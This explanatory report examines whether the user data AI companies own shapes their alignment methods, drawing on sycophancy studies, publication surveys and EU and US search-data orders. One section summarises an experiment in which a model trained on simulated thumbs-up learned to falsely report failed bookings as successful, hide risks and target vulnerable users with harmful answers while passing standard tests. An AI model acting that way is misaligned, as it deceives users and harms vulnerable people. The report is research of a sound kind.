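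Products record revealed preferences most easily, and Gabriel gives three reasons not to rely on them. People sometimes prefer things that harm them, for example because of addiction or ignorance. They also have preferences about how others should behave, and some of these preferences are malicious. People who have had few opportunities may have learned to want less than they deserve. Revealed preferences are also hard to identify in practice, because the same behaviour fits many explanations, as Meta found with hearts.

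*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly argues that clicks may neither benefit people nor reflect their values. It also raises the question of whose preferences should count. This is difficult to settle for Meta's ad-writing tool, because its users are advertisers who want sales, while the clicks come from people who see the ads and may want honest information.

A company could aim for values instead, but it would first have to define them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that Gabriel's definition is too vague to put into practice. It proposes defining values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are only a means to something else. A company would have to ask people about these criteria, because a log of their choices doesn't include their reasons.

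Gabriel also doubts that engineers can build a general method first and choose the values later. Reinforcement learning maximises a score, which suits moral theories based on maximising something good, such as happiness. It fits less well with rights that no benefit can override. RedNote's gated reward has this weakness. If data affects the choice of method, it could also affect which values a company can build in.

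### Do people approve of what is good for them?

Several experiments suggest that people often approve of answers that aren't good for them, so the difference between preferences and interests matters. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's, and trusted the sycophantic model more.

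*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. Most participants who could choose between styles preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. In a three-week study, people who used sycophantic AI became nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions. A company that recorded only which chatbot people chose would count the sycophantic one as a success.

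However, people don't always like the most flattering answer best. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants gave an objective chatbot 3.73 out of 5 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version. Of the four versions tested, the ordinary one had the highest average ratings for both trust and satisfaction. Training on these ratings would have discouraged the objective style but wouldn't necessarily have produced the most extreme flattery.

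### What happens when a model trains on approval?

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what training on approval can do to a model. They took Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which had already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down of simulated users. The experiment covered 28 situations of four kinds:

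- In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage desires such as drug use or theft.
- When a booking failed, it learned to tell the user that it had succeeded.
- When users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking, it learned to leave out the risks.
- When they asked political questions, it learned to agree strongly with even extreme views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. In another version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful answers. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave harmful answers only to them.

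Some invented numbers explain why training would find such a small group. Suppose a good answer has an average approval of 0.8 among most users and 0.3 among the vulnerable 2%, while a harmful answer has 0.1 and 0.9. Then the average approval is

good answers for everyone: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790

harmful answers for the vulnerable only: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802

Targeting the vulnerable users raises average approval by about 1.5%, so an A/B test would show a slight improvement.

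Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by adding ordinary safety data, but this did little to reduce it, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. They also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the model from learning to lie, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the trained models.

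The experiment had no real users, and approval was the model's only reward. Companies usually combine approval with other rewards, as Meta did with hearts. Williams and colleagues have shown that a model can learn in training to find and exploit people who reward bad answers, but not how often this happens in real products.

Sycophancy also has other sources. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. For one model, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose by 2.2 points during preference training and by 11.7 points in a later stage with verifiable rewards.

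This counts against blaming preference data for all flattery. But the models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their preference data wasn't made up of user reactions to a live product. Leading companies' models had also written many of the example answers used in the earlier training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that those models had been through preference training themselves, so the smaller ones may have inherited its effects.

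Earlier evidence about when sycophancy begins in training is also inconsistent. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that Perez and others found sycophancy in models with no post-training, but that the result did not replicate on OpenAI's base models.

### Are annotators any better?

Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators are also poor stand-ins for users because they follow written guidelines and may not share ordinary people's goals. Annotators are often unrepresentative too. Chalkidis reports that about 75% of InstructGPT's annotators were under 35 and about 90% had a university education.

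Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) compared the two groups' choices in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using three public datasets. Chatbot Arena contains votes by real users, HH-RLHF contains choices by Anthropic's crowdworkers, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators from five countries. An AI grader scored how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

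| Type of claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claims | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, the crowdworkers favoured agreement slightly more than the real users did. Much of the crowdworkers' preference was harmless, because agreeing with a valid claim is usually right. The users favoured agreement more than the crowdworkers did when a moral or personal claim was invalid. The users' preference for agreement was also stronger when the stakes were high (16.3 points) than when they were low (7.8), while the crowdworkers' was weaker (2.9 points when high and 12.5 when low).

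This fits the idea that user feedback encourages flattery where it does most harm. Real users judged answers to their own questions, whereas the crowdworkers played the part of a user. However, the datasets also contain different questions and answers from different models, which could explain some of the gap. The figure of 23.4 is also uncertain, because the breakdown includes any category with more than 100 comparisons, and a category near that minimum would have a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also did not train models on these choices to test their effect.

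Williams and colleagues believe that models can learn to fool annotators too, but that annotators are harder to target individually. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, whereas a user's messages reveal a lot about her. Data about users can cause problems even without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before a question, 14 models wrongly agreed with that user an average of 7 percentage points more often. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

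AI judges can also reward flattery, so avoiding user data doesn't remove the risk. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy. The supportiveness instructions rewarded answers that "validate their views". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on each set of instructions, and again on instructions that favoured the opposite value. On average, the models wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time when trained to promote the values and 36.9% when trained to favour their opposites.

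This difference is small, and the researchers had picked values that were likely to produce it. When they chose 20 values at random, some increased wrongful agreement and others reduced it. Still, all 20 selected values increased it, although the request to Claude Opus did not mention sycophancy. A company that relies on written principles therefore also has to check how its judges interpret words like "supportive".

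## Is data the cause, or do other explanations fit better?

Surveys of published papers have found surprisingly little research by companies with millions of users on how their models behave with those users. If the data a company owns shapes its alignment methods, we would expect these companies to do a lot of this research.

### What do companies publish?

*Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) compared papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 as research on safety and reliability, of which 383 came from companies and 795 from universities.

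*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), the working paper that preceded the journal article, explains how they did this. They first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "alignment" and "bias", which roughly halved the sample. They then used an OpenAI model to pick out the papers that were really about safety or reliability and to put each into one of eight categories. For most of the analysis, they divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, for example, OpenAI was credited with half a paper. By this count, the companies had 255 safety papers and the universities had 438.

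The companies focused increasingly on alignment and testing before release, and less on problems such as bias in deployed models. Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words connected with risky areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. Just six company papers covered behavioural problems such as sycophancy and persuasion, and none covered addiction.

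The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers (67 of 1,527), most of which have nothing to do with safety. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, treats it as a share of safety work when it says that 96% of companies' safety work stops before deployment. The working paper gives the proportion of safety papers in each risky area for companies and universities together. If the same proportions hold for companies alone, about 32 of their 255 safety papers, or 12%, mention one of these areas. That is still a small share, and a paper that mentions an area didn't necessarily use data from a live product.

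The sample also leaves out much of the most relevant research. It ends before Meta published its methods for training on heart reactions and ad clicks, and it doesn't cover Cursor, Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance or RedNote. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on customers' prompts, appears only as an earlier version with no recorded citations. The classifier also might not have labeled a paper about raising click-through rates as safety research.

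An older, narrower survey, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest category was improving human feedback, with 31 papers. Interpretability, which tries to explain what a model is doing by examining its internal numbers, was second with 19.

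Interpretability is also the largest category in a more recent count, which includes research from outside companies. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an analysis on LessWrong, used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 were about interpretability, 457 about alignment training and only 53 about monitoring. Google DeepMind's researchers contributed to 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI's to 74 and Anthropic's to 51. The count excludes blog posts and reports, where a lot of safety research appears.

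Counting blog posts is difficult too. Finke's *How much of AI labs' research is safety* used a model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers, and found that safety made up a shrinking share of Anthropic's output. A reader then pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts on a separate site, which the count did not include.

### Why is there so little research on deployment?

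Even allowing for these gaps, companies with so much data on deployed models publish surprisingly little about those models. Perhaps the data doesn't direct their research, or perhaps it does and the companies keep the results private because they are valuable.

Companies keep some research private. ServiceNow, which sells software to businesses, is less likely to publish on technology it is building into its products, according to The Logic. When it does publish, it replaces its proprietary datasets with public ones. If other companies do the same, published papers will make private data look less important than it is.

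*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes DeepMind's stricter publication rules, which the Financial Times first reported in 2025. The rules include a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers and make it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in a product.

Many AI start-ups publish almost no research papers. John Ioannidis of Stanford and his colleagues looked for papers led by any of the 317 private AI companies worth over $1 billion that existed between 1998 and 2025. Xu (2026) reports in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper") that more than half of the companies had never led one. OpenAI has about 4,500 employees, but only eight people there had published five or more papers that met the study's criteria. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, says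 in the article that drug companies can protect published findings with patents, whereas AI companies often gain little from disclosure. The study didn't count blog posts, which many AI companies prefer to papers.

None of this shows that companies are especially secretive about methods that use deployment data. They have less reason to hide these methods than others, because rivals without the logs can't fully copy them. Meta, Cursor and Baidu have all described how they train on users' behaviour while keeping the data private.

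Companies have much stronger reasons to hide evidence of harm than to hide training methods. Strauss and colleagues point out that detailed logs can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, for which the company might be liable. A company could therefore publish a method for training on clicks but say nothing about how the resulting model affects people. Since the risky areas in the survey mostly concern harm, the lack of papers on them is weak evidence about how companies train their models.

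The best way to tell whether companies lack this research or keep it private is to look at records they didn't choose to publish. The antitrust case against Google produced a detailed account of how clicks train its ranking models, and Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* (2025) notes that the documents also discuss Chrome data. But the court found little evidence that Google trained Gemini on user interactions. So in the one case where outsiders could see internal records, they found extensive use of private data in search but no hidden alignment method based on clicks, though the plaintiffs may have missed one.

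Researchers could also check when papers on deployment are published. If companies are keeping results private, these papers should appear late, after the methods have lost their commercial value, and patents and job advertisements should mention unpublished work. If the data doesn't influence what companies research, there should be few traces of such work anywhere.

### How do the four predictions hold up?

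**The evidence only weakly supports the idea that companies' methods follow from the data they own.** Meta's ad-writing model learns from clicks and Cursor's autocomplete learns from accepted suggestions, as the idea predicts. But GitHub has the same kind of data as Cursor and trains Copilot with an AI grader, while RedNote uses searchers' behaviour to test its model and not to reward it. The examples also suffer from selection bias, because a search for alignment methods based on clicks will find companies that train on clicks and probably miss companies that have clicks but don't use them.

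Meta's data influenced how its teams built their reward models more than it influenced their overall approach. One team had heart reactions to single replies and another had ad records that came in pairs, so they trained their reward models differently. The structure of the data can explain this difference, but Meta's leadership and computing power can't. Both teams used reinforcement learning with a reward model. A third team, which built Meta's AI characters, also had reactions but relied mainly on paid annotators.

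**There is little evidence so far that methods change when access changes.** Anthropic gained access to more conversations and kept written principles at the centre of its training. GitHub gained access to individual customers' data in April 2026, but seven months later Microsoft was still using an AI grader for Copilot. OpenAI did add a reward based on users' ratings, but only in April 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's launch, so having the ratings was not enough by itself to make OpenAI use them this way. These cases are evidence against a quick switch to user data, but not against a slow one.

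Apple's refusal to collect private emails clearly affected its method. This suggests that restrictions may have a more visible effect than new access, perhaps because a restriction forces a company to find an alternative, while new data only gives it another option. However, Apple was working under a standing promise, and its access didn't change during the period.

The evidence half supports the prediction that companies without data find substitutes. Anthropic developed AI feedback before it had a public chatbot, and DeepSeek trained a reasoning model with automatic checks. But almost any theory would predict that companies use what they can get. The more distinctive part of the prediction is that companies with large logs should rely less on substitutes, and there is little sign of this. RedNote and Microsoft use AI judges, and Meta pays annotators. However, no company has published a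 full breakdown of where its training rewards come from, so a difference in degree could easily go unnoticed.

### Could the business model explain the pattern?

The business model is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because it also produces the data. Meta has records of ad clicks because it sells advertising, and it wants more clicks for the same reason. It might have trained its ad-writing model on clicks even if it had needed to buy the records from someone else.

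The two explanations can both be true. Meta's researchers had a business reason to increase clicks and an archive of clicks to learn from. Without the archive, they might have had the same goal but trained on annotators' judgements. To show that data has an effect separate from the business model, researchers need to compare companies with the same business model but different data, or the reverse.

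The existing cases don't separate the effects of data from those of the product well. Cursor and GitHub sell similar products and collect similar data but use different rewards, so neither factor explains the difference. X's Community Notes ratings are public, but their unusual structure still led researchers to propose a new method. This suggests that the kind of data can matter even when nobody has exclusive access to it, which is different from saying that ownership matters.

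Commercial incentives don't fully predict a company's choices either. The AI Disclosures Project blames OpenAI's rushed release of the update that flattered users on competition for market share. It also quotes Lambert, who considers the update an honest technical mistake and says OpenAI's culture favours useful answers over engagement. Both could be right, because competition may have led OpenAI to release a model whose faults nobody intended.

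### What else could explain the choice of method?

Beliefs about AI risk may explain what companies study before release. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale risks was an important motive for the founders of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Strauss and colleagues also attribute the emphasis on alignment and testing partly to worries that AI could threaten humanity's survival. A motive that all three companies share can't explain the differences between them, but more specific beliefs might. Anthropic produced most of the interpretability papers in the older survey, and Delaney and colleagues suggest this may reflect the company's values and history. Anthropic's beliefs also explain its continued use of a constitution better than its access to user data does.

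Interpretability research needs no user data. Researchers need access to a model's internal numbers and enough computing power to study them, and any company that trains its own models has both. Interpretability made up 24% of the company papers in Delaney and colleagues' survey and 28% of the safety papers at the three conferences. A large part of alignment research therefore has no obvious connection to search logs, clicks or chats. User data is more likely to influence research on how a model should respond to people.

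Computing power determines whether a company can run a method. A company with less hardware than DeepSeek or RedNote might have had to choose a simpler one. But computing power has little bearing on what a company should reward. With the same hardware, it could train a model on predicted clicks, annotators' preferences or an AI judge's verdicts.

Staff who change companies should make methods more alike, because they can take their knowledge but not the company's logs. Nolan reports estimates by the firm Zeki Data that, of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months, about 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Noncompete clauses will slow the spread of some methods. DeepMind has used them to keep certain employees out of rival companies for up to a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About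 Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). If data leads companies to develop different methods, this movement of staff could be hiding part of the effect.

Published methods spread even more easily. RLHF began as a safety technique, as Delaney and colleagues point out, but it also made models more useful, so companies had a commercial reason to adopt it. Alibaba used DPO to train on ad clicks, Baidu used it to train on clicks on suggested questions, and WildFeedback used it to train on complaints in conversations. The spread of standard methods explains these shared algorithms better than data ownership does, but it doesn't explain why the training data was clicks in two cases and complaints in the third.

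Legal risk explains what companies avoid better than it explains which methods they choose. It can stop them from training on data they hold, as the Federal Trade Commission's order did with children's Alexa recordings. It also gives them a reason not to study harms that might later appear in a lawsuit. Many methods could satisfy the same law, so legal risk rarely explains why a company chose one permitted method over another.

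Standard methods and staff moving between companies help explain why companies use similar algorithms, while beliefs help explain research that doesn't involve users. Data and the business model best explain which user signals go into the reward, but the published cases can't show how much each contributes.

### An experiment to separate data from the business model

A large company or research funder could tell these explanations apart by giving 60 small teams of engineers the same openly available model, budget and computing power. Each team would decide for itself what counts as a good answer and train a shopping assistant to give such answers.

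The organisers would randomly give half of the teams a free log of shoppers' clicks and reactions. The other half, the comparison group, could buy the same log for what it would cost to collect. All the teams could buy annotators' comparisons and AI judgements at the same prices. The comparison group must be able to buy the log, because otherwise it would have no choice but to use less of this data.

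In a separate random assignment, the organisers would tell half of the teams that the assistant will earn money from advertising and the other half that it will earn money from subscriptions. This would produce four groups of 15 teams. Randomisation should balance engineers' beliefs and previous experience across the groups.

The main outcome would be how much shoppers' behaviour influences each team's final reward. The weights a team puts on its rewards can't show this reliably, because reward models don't share a fixed scale. Instead, the organisers could score the same 1,000 pairs of answers with and without the parts of the reward based on shoppers' behaviour, and count how often the preferred answer changes. Here are some invented results:

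| Group | If only data ownership matters | If only the business model matters |
|---|---|---|
| Free log, advertising | 40% | 40% |
| Free log, subscriptions | 40% | 15% |
| Log for sale, advertising | 15% | 40% |
| Log for sale, subscriptions | 15% | 15% |

If both matter, the results would fall between these patterns. The organisers could also ask reviewers who don't know which group each team is in to compare the teams' written definitions of a good answer. This would test whether owning data changes what engineers mean by alignment as well as how they train for it.

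Suppose results vary between teams with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The comparison between the 30 teams with a free log and the 30 without one would have a standard error of

20 × √(1/30 + 1/30) ≈ 5.2 points.

The experiment would then have about an 83% chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points at the usual 5% significance level. It would usually miss a difference of 5 points.

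A short experiment can't reproduce the habits, tools and metrics that a company builds up over years. Telling engineers that a product will earn money from advertising also influences them much less than working for a company that depends on advertising. Researchers would therefore also need to follow real companies whose access to data changes for reasons outside their control, such as a court order. They could compare these companies' training methods with those of companies that make the same kind of product but whose access didn't change. Anthropic's and GitHub's policy changes are less useful for this, because a company may ask for more data after deciding how to use it.

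Studying real companies would require confidential training records from before and after each change, and companies may be reluctant to let outsiders publish findings from those records. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI have already sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish because they worry about trade secrets.

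## Do data-sharing and privacy rules change which methods are possible?

A regulator may soon change some companies' access to data in the way such a study would need. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to share data from its search engine with rivals, including companies whose AI chatbots search the web. The order specifies how Google must comply with the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts the largest online platforms. Sharing must begin in January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

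### Why was Google's first dataset of little use?

Google had offered rivals a search dataset since March 2024, but it left out any query that fewer than 30 signed-in users had typed in exactly the same words over the previous 13 months. PPC Land, a trade publication that reviewed most of the Commission's reasoning, reports that 80–90% of the distinct queries typed over such a period come from just one user each. Google's privacy rules therefore removed 90–100% of distinct queries. They removed only 30–40% of the total volume, because people type popular queries many times. A small search engine can learn about popular queries from its own users, but it needs help with the rare ones.

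The data were also about four and a half months old on average, and a large company would have paid €9.9 million for one quarter of the full European dataset. Only one company took out a licence, and it got just a small sample.

The Commission's method checks the parts of a query instead of the whole. Software picks out names, addresses and phone numbers, then splits the rest into words. Google must keep the query if more than 50 signed-in users have searched for each part, unless the query is unusually long. Suppose three people search for "gluten free bakery dundrum". Google's old rule removes this query, but the new one keeps it because many people have searched for each word. The new rule would almost always remove a query containing a private person's full name and address. It removes 10–20% of unique queries.

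Google must also hide each user in a group of at least 1,000 people who searched on the same day with the same location, language and type of device. If a region has too few such users, Google shares only the country, and if the country also has too few, it deletes the query. The words of a query can still identify someone, however large the group, so the Commission also relies on contracts that forbid recipients from trying to identify users or combining the data with their own records. Apple's method for emails depends less on trusting the recipient, because it adds enough noise to limit what any one device reveals.

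Google told journalists that its security team had linked queries to named users in under two hours. The Commission replied that the test had taken 10 to 15 engineers at least two months, left out the contractual safeguards, and used worst cases. The Commission's own experts used a language model to guess which queries came from the same person. They checked the five most sensitive of 30,000 guesses by hand, and none directly identified anyone. Neither result shows how often a determined attacker would succeed.

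### Who gets the data, and on what terms?

Google must share queries, the results it displayed, their positions on the page, what people clicked and roughly how long they looked. It must also link as many as three related queries from one person, so recipients can see some rephrased searches. The order covers Google's AI Overviews and the first query of each session in AI Mode, its conversational search. It doesn't cover the Gemini chatbot, which the Commission left for later discussions. Google does not share its ranking algorithms or users' search histories.

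The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sets out which companies can get data from Google. A company must run a search service, which can be part of a chatbot, with at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. The company must also have operated there for two years or, if it is less than two years old, have raised more than €50 million. Google can reject companies that are under EU sanctions or controlled by certain high-risk countries. An independent auditor must approve a company's safeguards before the company gets any data, then check them again within six months and every year after that.

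Google wanted a price based on what the data are worth to the recipient. The Commission instead chose the extra cost of sharing plus a limited return on the capital required, with a possible further margin for very large recipients. It gave Google until September 2026 to provide draft licences and test samples, until November to finish the dataset and until January 2027 to set the price. Each recipient can then access the data for up to five years.

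### Which methods would this open to rivals?

Recipients can use the data only to improve search. A chatbot company can use it to train the system that finds documents for its chatbot, which improves grounding, but not the general-purpose model that writes the answers. The table shows how these terms would apply to methods from earlier sections. Its entries are inferences, since the Commission doesn't discuss these methods.

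| Method | Could a rival use Google's data for it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking documents by clicks, as Google does for Gemini | Yes | The Commission lists ranking and grounding as permitted uses |
| Suggesting related searches, as Baidu does | Yes, with a separate model for search | Related searches are a permitted use |
| Training a model to answer searches, as RedNote did | Unclear for a specialised search model; no for a general-purpose one | The ban covers general-purpose models |
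| Rewarding a chatbot for hearts or thumbs-up | No | The data contain no ratings of a chatbot's answers |
| Testing a new model on past chats, as OpenAI does | No | The data contain searches, not full conversations |

The third row is unclear because the contract also requires recipients to test any chatbot model they fine-tune on the data, to make sure it doesn't reproduce people's queries. So the Commission expects some chatbots to be trained on the data. A company could argue that it is only teaching its model to search better, but the same weights would also be used to write poems and emails.

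Removing the ban would not make every method possible. The data record how people reacted to Google's results at least seven days earlier, so they can't be on-policy for another company's model. A rival could learn what people ask, but it would still need its own users, annotators or AI judges to find out whether its answers were good.

The shared data could be enough for ranking. Google trained RankEmbed on a sample from at most 70 days of logs, and recipients can keep the shared data for 13 months, the same period that Navboost covers. However, they would have only European searches and none of the scores from Google's human raters.

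It's less certain that chatbots would give noticeably better answers. The Commission argues that Google's chatbots find web content better than ChatGPT or Claude because of Google's search data, but the American court found that Gemini had no distinct advantage in factuality. Both could be right if the search data helps mostly with rare queries, or if a model often answers correctly despite reading worse documents.

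The order could still influence which methods companies choose, because it makes grounding cheaper but does not make it cheaper to reward answers. Researchers could also use the order to test the prediction that methods change when access changes, by comparing companies just above the 50,000-user threshold with companies just below it, which differ little except in their access. There may be too few such companies for a reliable result, and the largest chatbots are far above the threshold.

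### Court challenges in Europe and the United States

Google appealed against the European order in September 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* quotes Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, who said that sharing such personal queries without adequate safeguards "would cause irreversible harm to user privacy". Google also asked the EU's General Court to suspend the order, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Unless the court suspends it, Google has to start sharing data before the judges rule on the appeal.

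The American remedy is older but has moved more slowly. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search data with rivals to "narrow the scale gap" (Fortune, 2025). The order covers data about users' searches and, unlike the European one, data about Google's index of the web. Generative AI companies such as OpenAI can benefit from it. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the judge to defer the order, arguing that even if it won, it could not recover trade secrets it had already shared (Reuters, *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data*, 2026).

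In May, Mehta refused to pause the data-sharing order. He reasoned that sharing was "still months away", so nobody could yet say what harm it would do (MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). Google can ask again once a competitor is about to get access, according to Perlman's *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties* (2026). In October, Google and the Justice Department were still arguing about how to carry out the order. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they jointly asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as 9 December.

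### When would a company share data willingly?

Some companies sell data to AI developers without being ordered to. *Layered Data Layered Power* cites deals worth $60 million that the social network Reddit made with both Google and OpenAI. A company might even gain by paying a rival to take its own data. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a model of a publisher and an AI company that compete for the same users.

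The publisher first shares a fraction α of its data. The AI company then buys an amount x from paid experts, at a cost of c per unit, and can hold at most 1 unit in total. Users stay with the publisher only if the AI company lacks what they want. If all the users together are worth 1 to either company, the profits are

publisher: (1 − α)(1 − x) + mα

AI company: 1 − (1 − α)(1 − x) − cx − mα

Here m is the price per unit that the AI company pays for the publisher's data. If m is negative, the publisher pays the AI company. Taitler and colleagues give an example in which c is 0.32 and m is −0.1. If the publisher shares nothing, the AI company buys all its data from experts and wins all the users. The publisher then earns 0 and the AI company earns 0.68.

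If the publisher shares 68% of its data, the AI company has no reason to buy the other 32% from experts, because doing so would cost 0.102 and win it users worth 0.102. The publisher keeps 32% of the users and earns 0.252 after paying the AI company, which earns 0.748. Both earn more than they would without sharing.

This depends on experts being expensive. By the same formulas, if experts charged 0.1, the publisher would share only 45% and the AI company would buy the rest. Cheap substitutes such as AI feedback and distillation could therefore weaken this motive for sharing. The model is also about content that users want to read, whereas clicks only help a company improve its product.

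If a regulator instead forced the publisher to share everything for free, the publisher would lose all its users and earn nothing. Google would face less danger because it would keep its algorithms and part of its data. But the example helps explain the objection that forced sharing weakens the incentive to collect data, because rivals can benefit from an investment they didn't make.

Taitler and colleagues can't test this objection because they treat the publisher's dataset as given. Suppose a new kind of feedback costs a company €10 million to collect, and is worth €12 million to the company if it keeps it to itself but only €8 million if rivals get it too. The company will collect the feedback only if it can keep it to itself, and a price that covers just the cost of sharing won't change its decision.

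The objection is fairly weak for search logs. Google records clicks while running a search engine that advertising pays for, and would probably keep recording them. The Commission also lets Google charge more if Google shows that its own use of the data doesn't cover the cost of collecting them. The objection is much stronger for judgements that a company pays for, such as RedNote's 40,000 labelled examples. The European order doesn't cover these, because it applies only to data that search users generate.

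Sharing could also discourage recipients from building anything of their own. The Commission gives this as a reason for the five-year limit and the delay of at least seven days.

### Can outside researchers study deployed models?

Both orders give data to competitors but not to independent researchers. Strauss and colleagues, who found that few company papers deal with deployed models, recommend giving outside researchers more access to deployment data.

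Getting access can be slow even for a regulator. In March 2025, the Commission asked Google for one week of Irish search data to check the company's anonymisation. It got usable access in July, found inconsistencies and received a new dataset in September. Academics would be in a weaker position because they can't compel a company to answer.

The European order suggests one possible arrangement, in which researchers would work with anonymised chats inside a secure system that they couldn't copy anything from, and an auditor would check that they followed the rules. Alternatively, researchers could send their tests to a company, which would run them on its own chats, much as OpenAI does before a release, and return only the totals. This would expose fewer private conversations, but the researchers would have to trust the company's choice of chats and couldn't look for problems they hadn't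 thought of.

Outsiders can already use public chat collections to develop training methods, as WildFeedback shows, and to replay old conversations with new models. But these collections are too small to reveal rare failures. If a model misbehaves in one conversation per million, replaying the 148,715 WildChat conversations that WildFeedback searched would turn up no cases about 86% of the time, while a company that replayed 100 million conversations would expect to find about 100 cases. A replay also can't show how people would respond to the new model's answers, because the users in the collection were replying to an older model.
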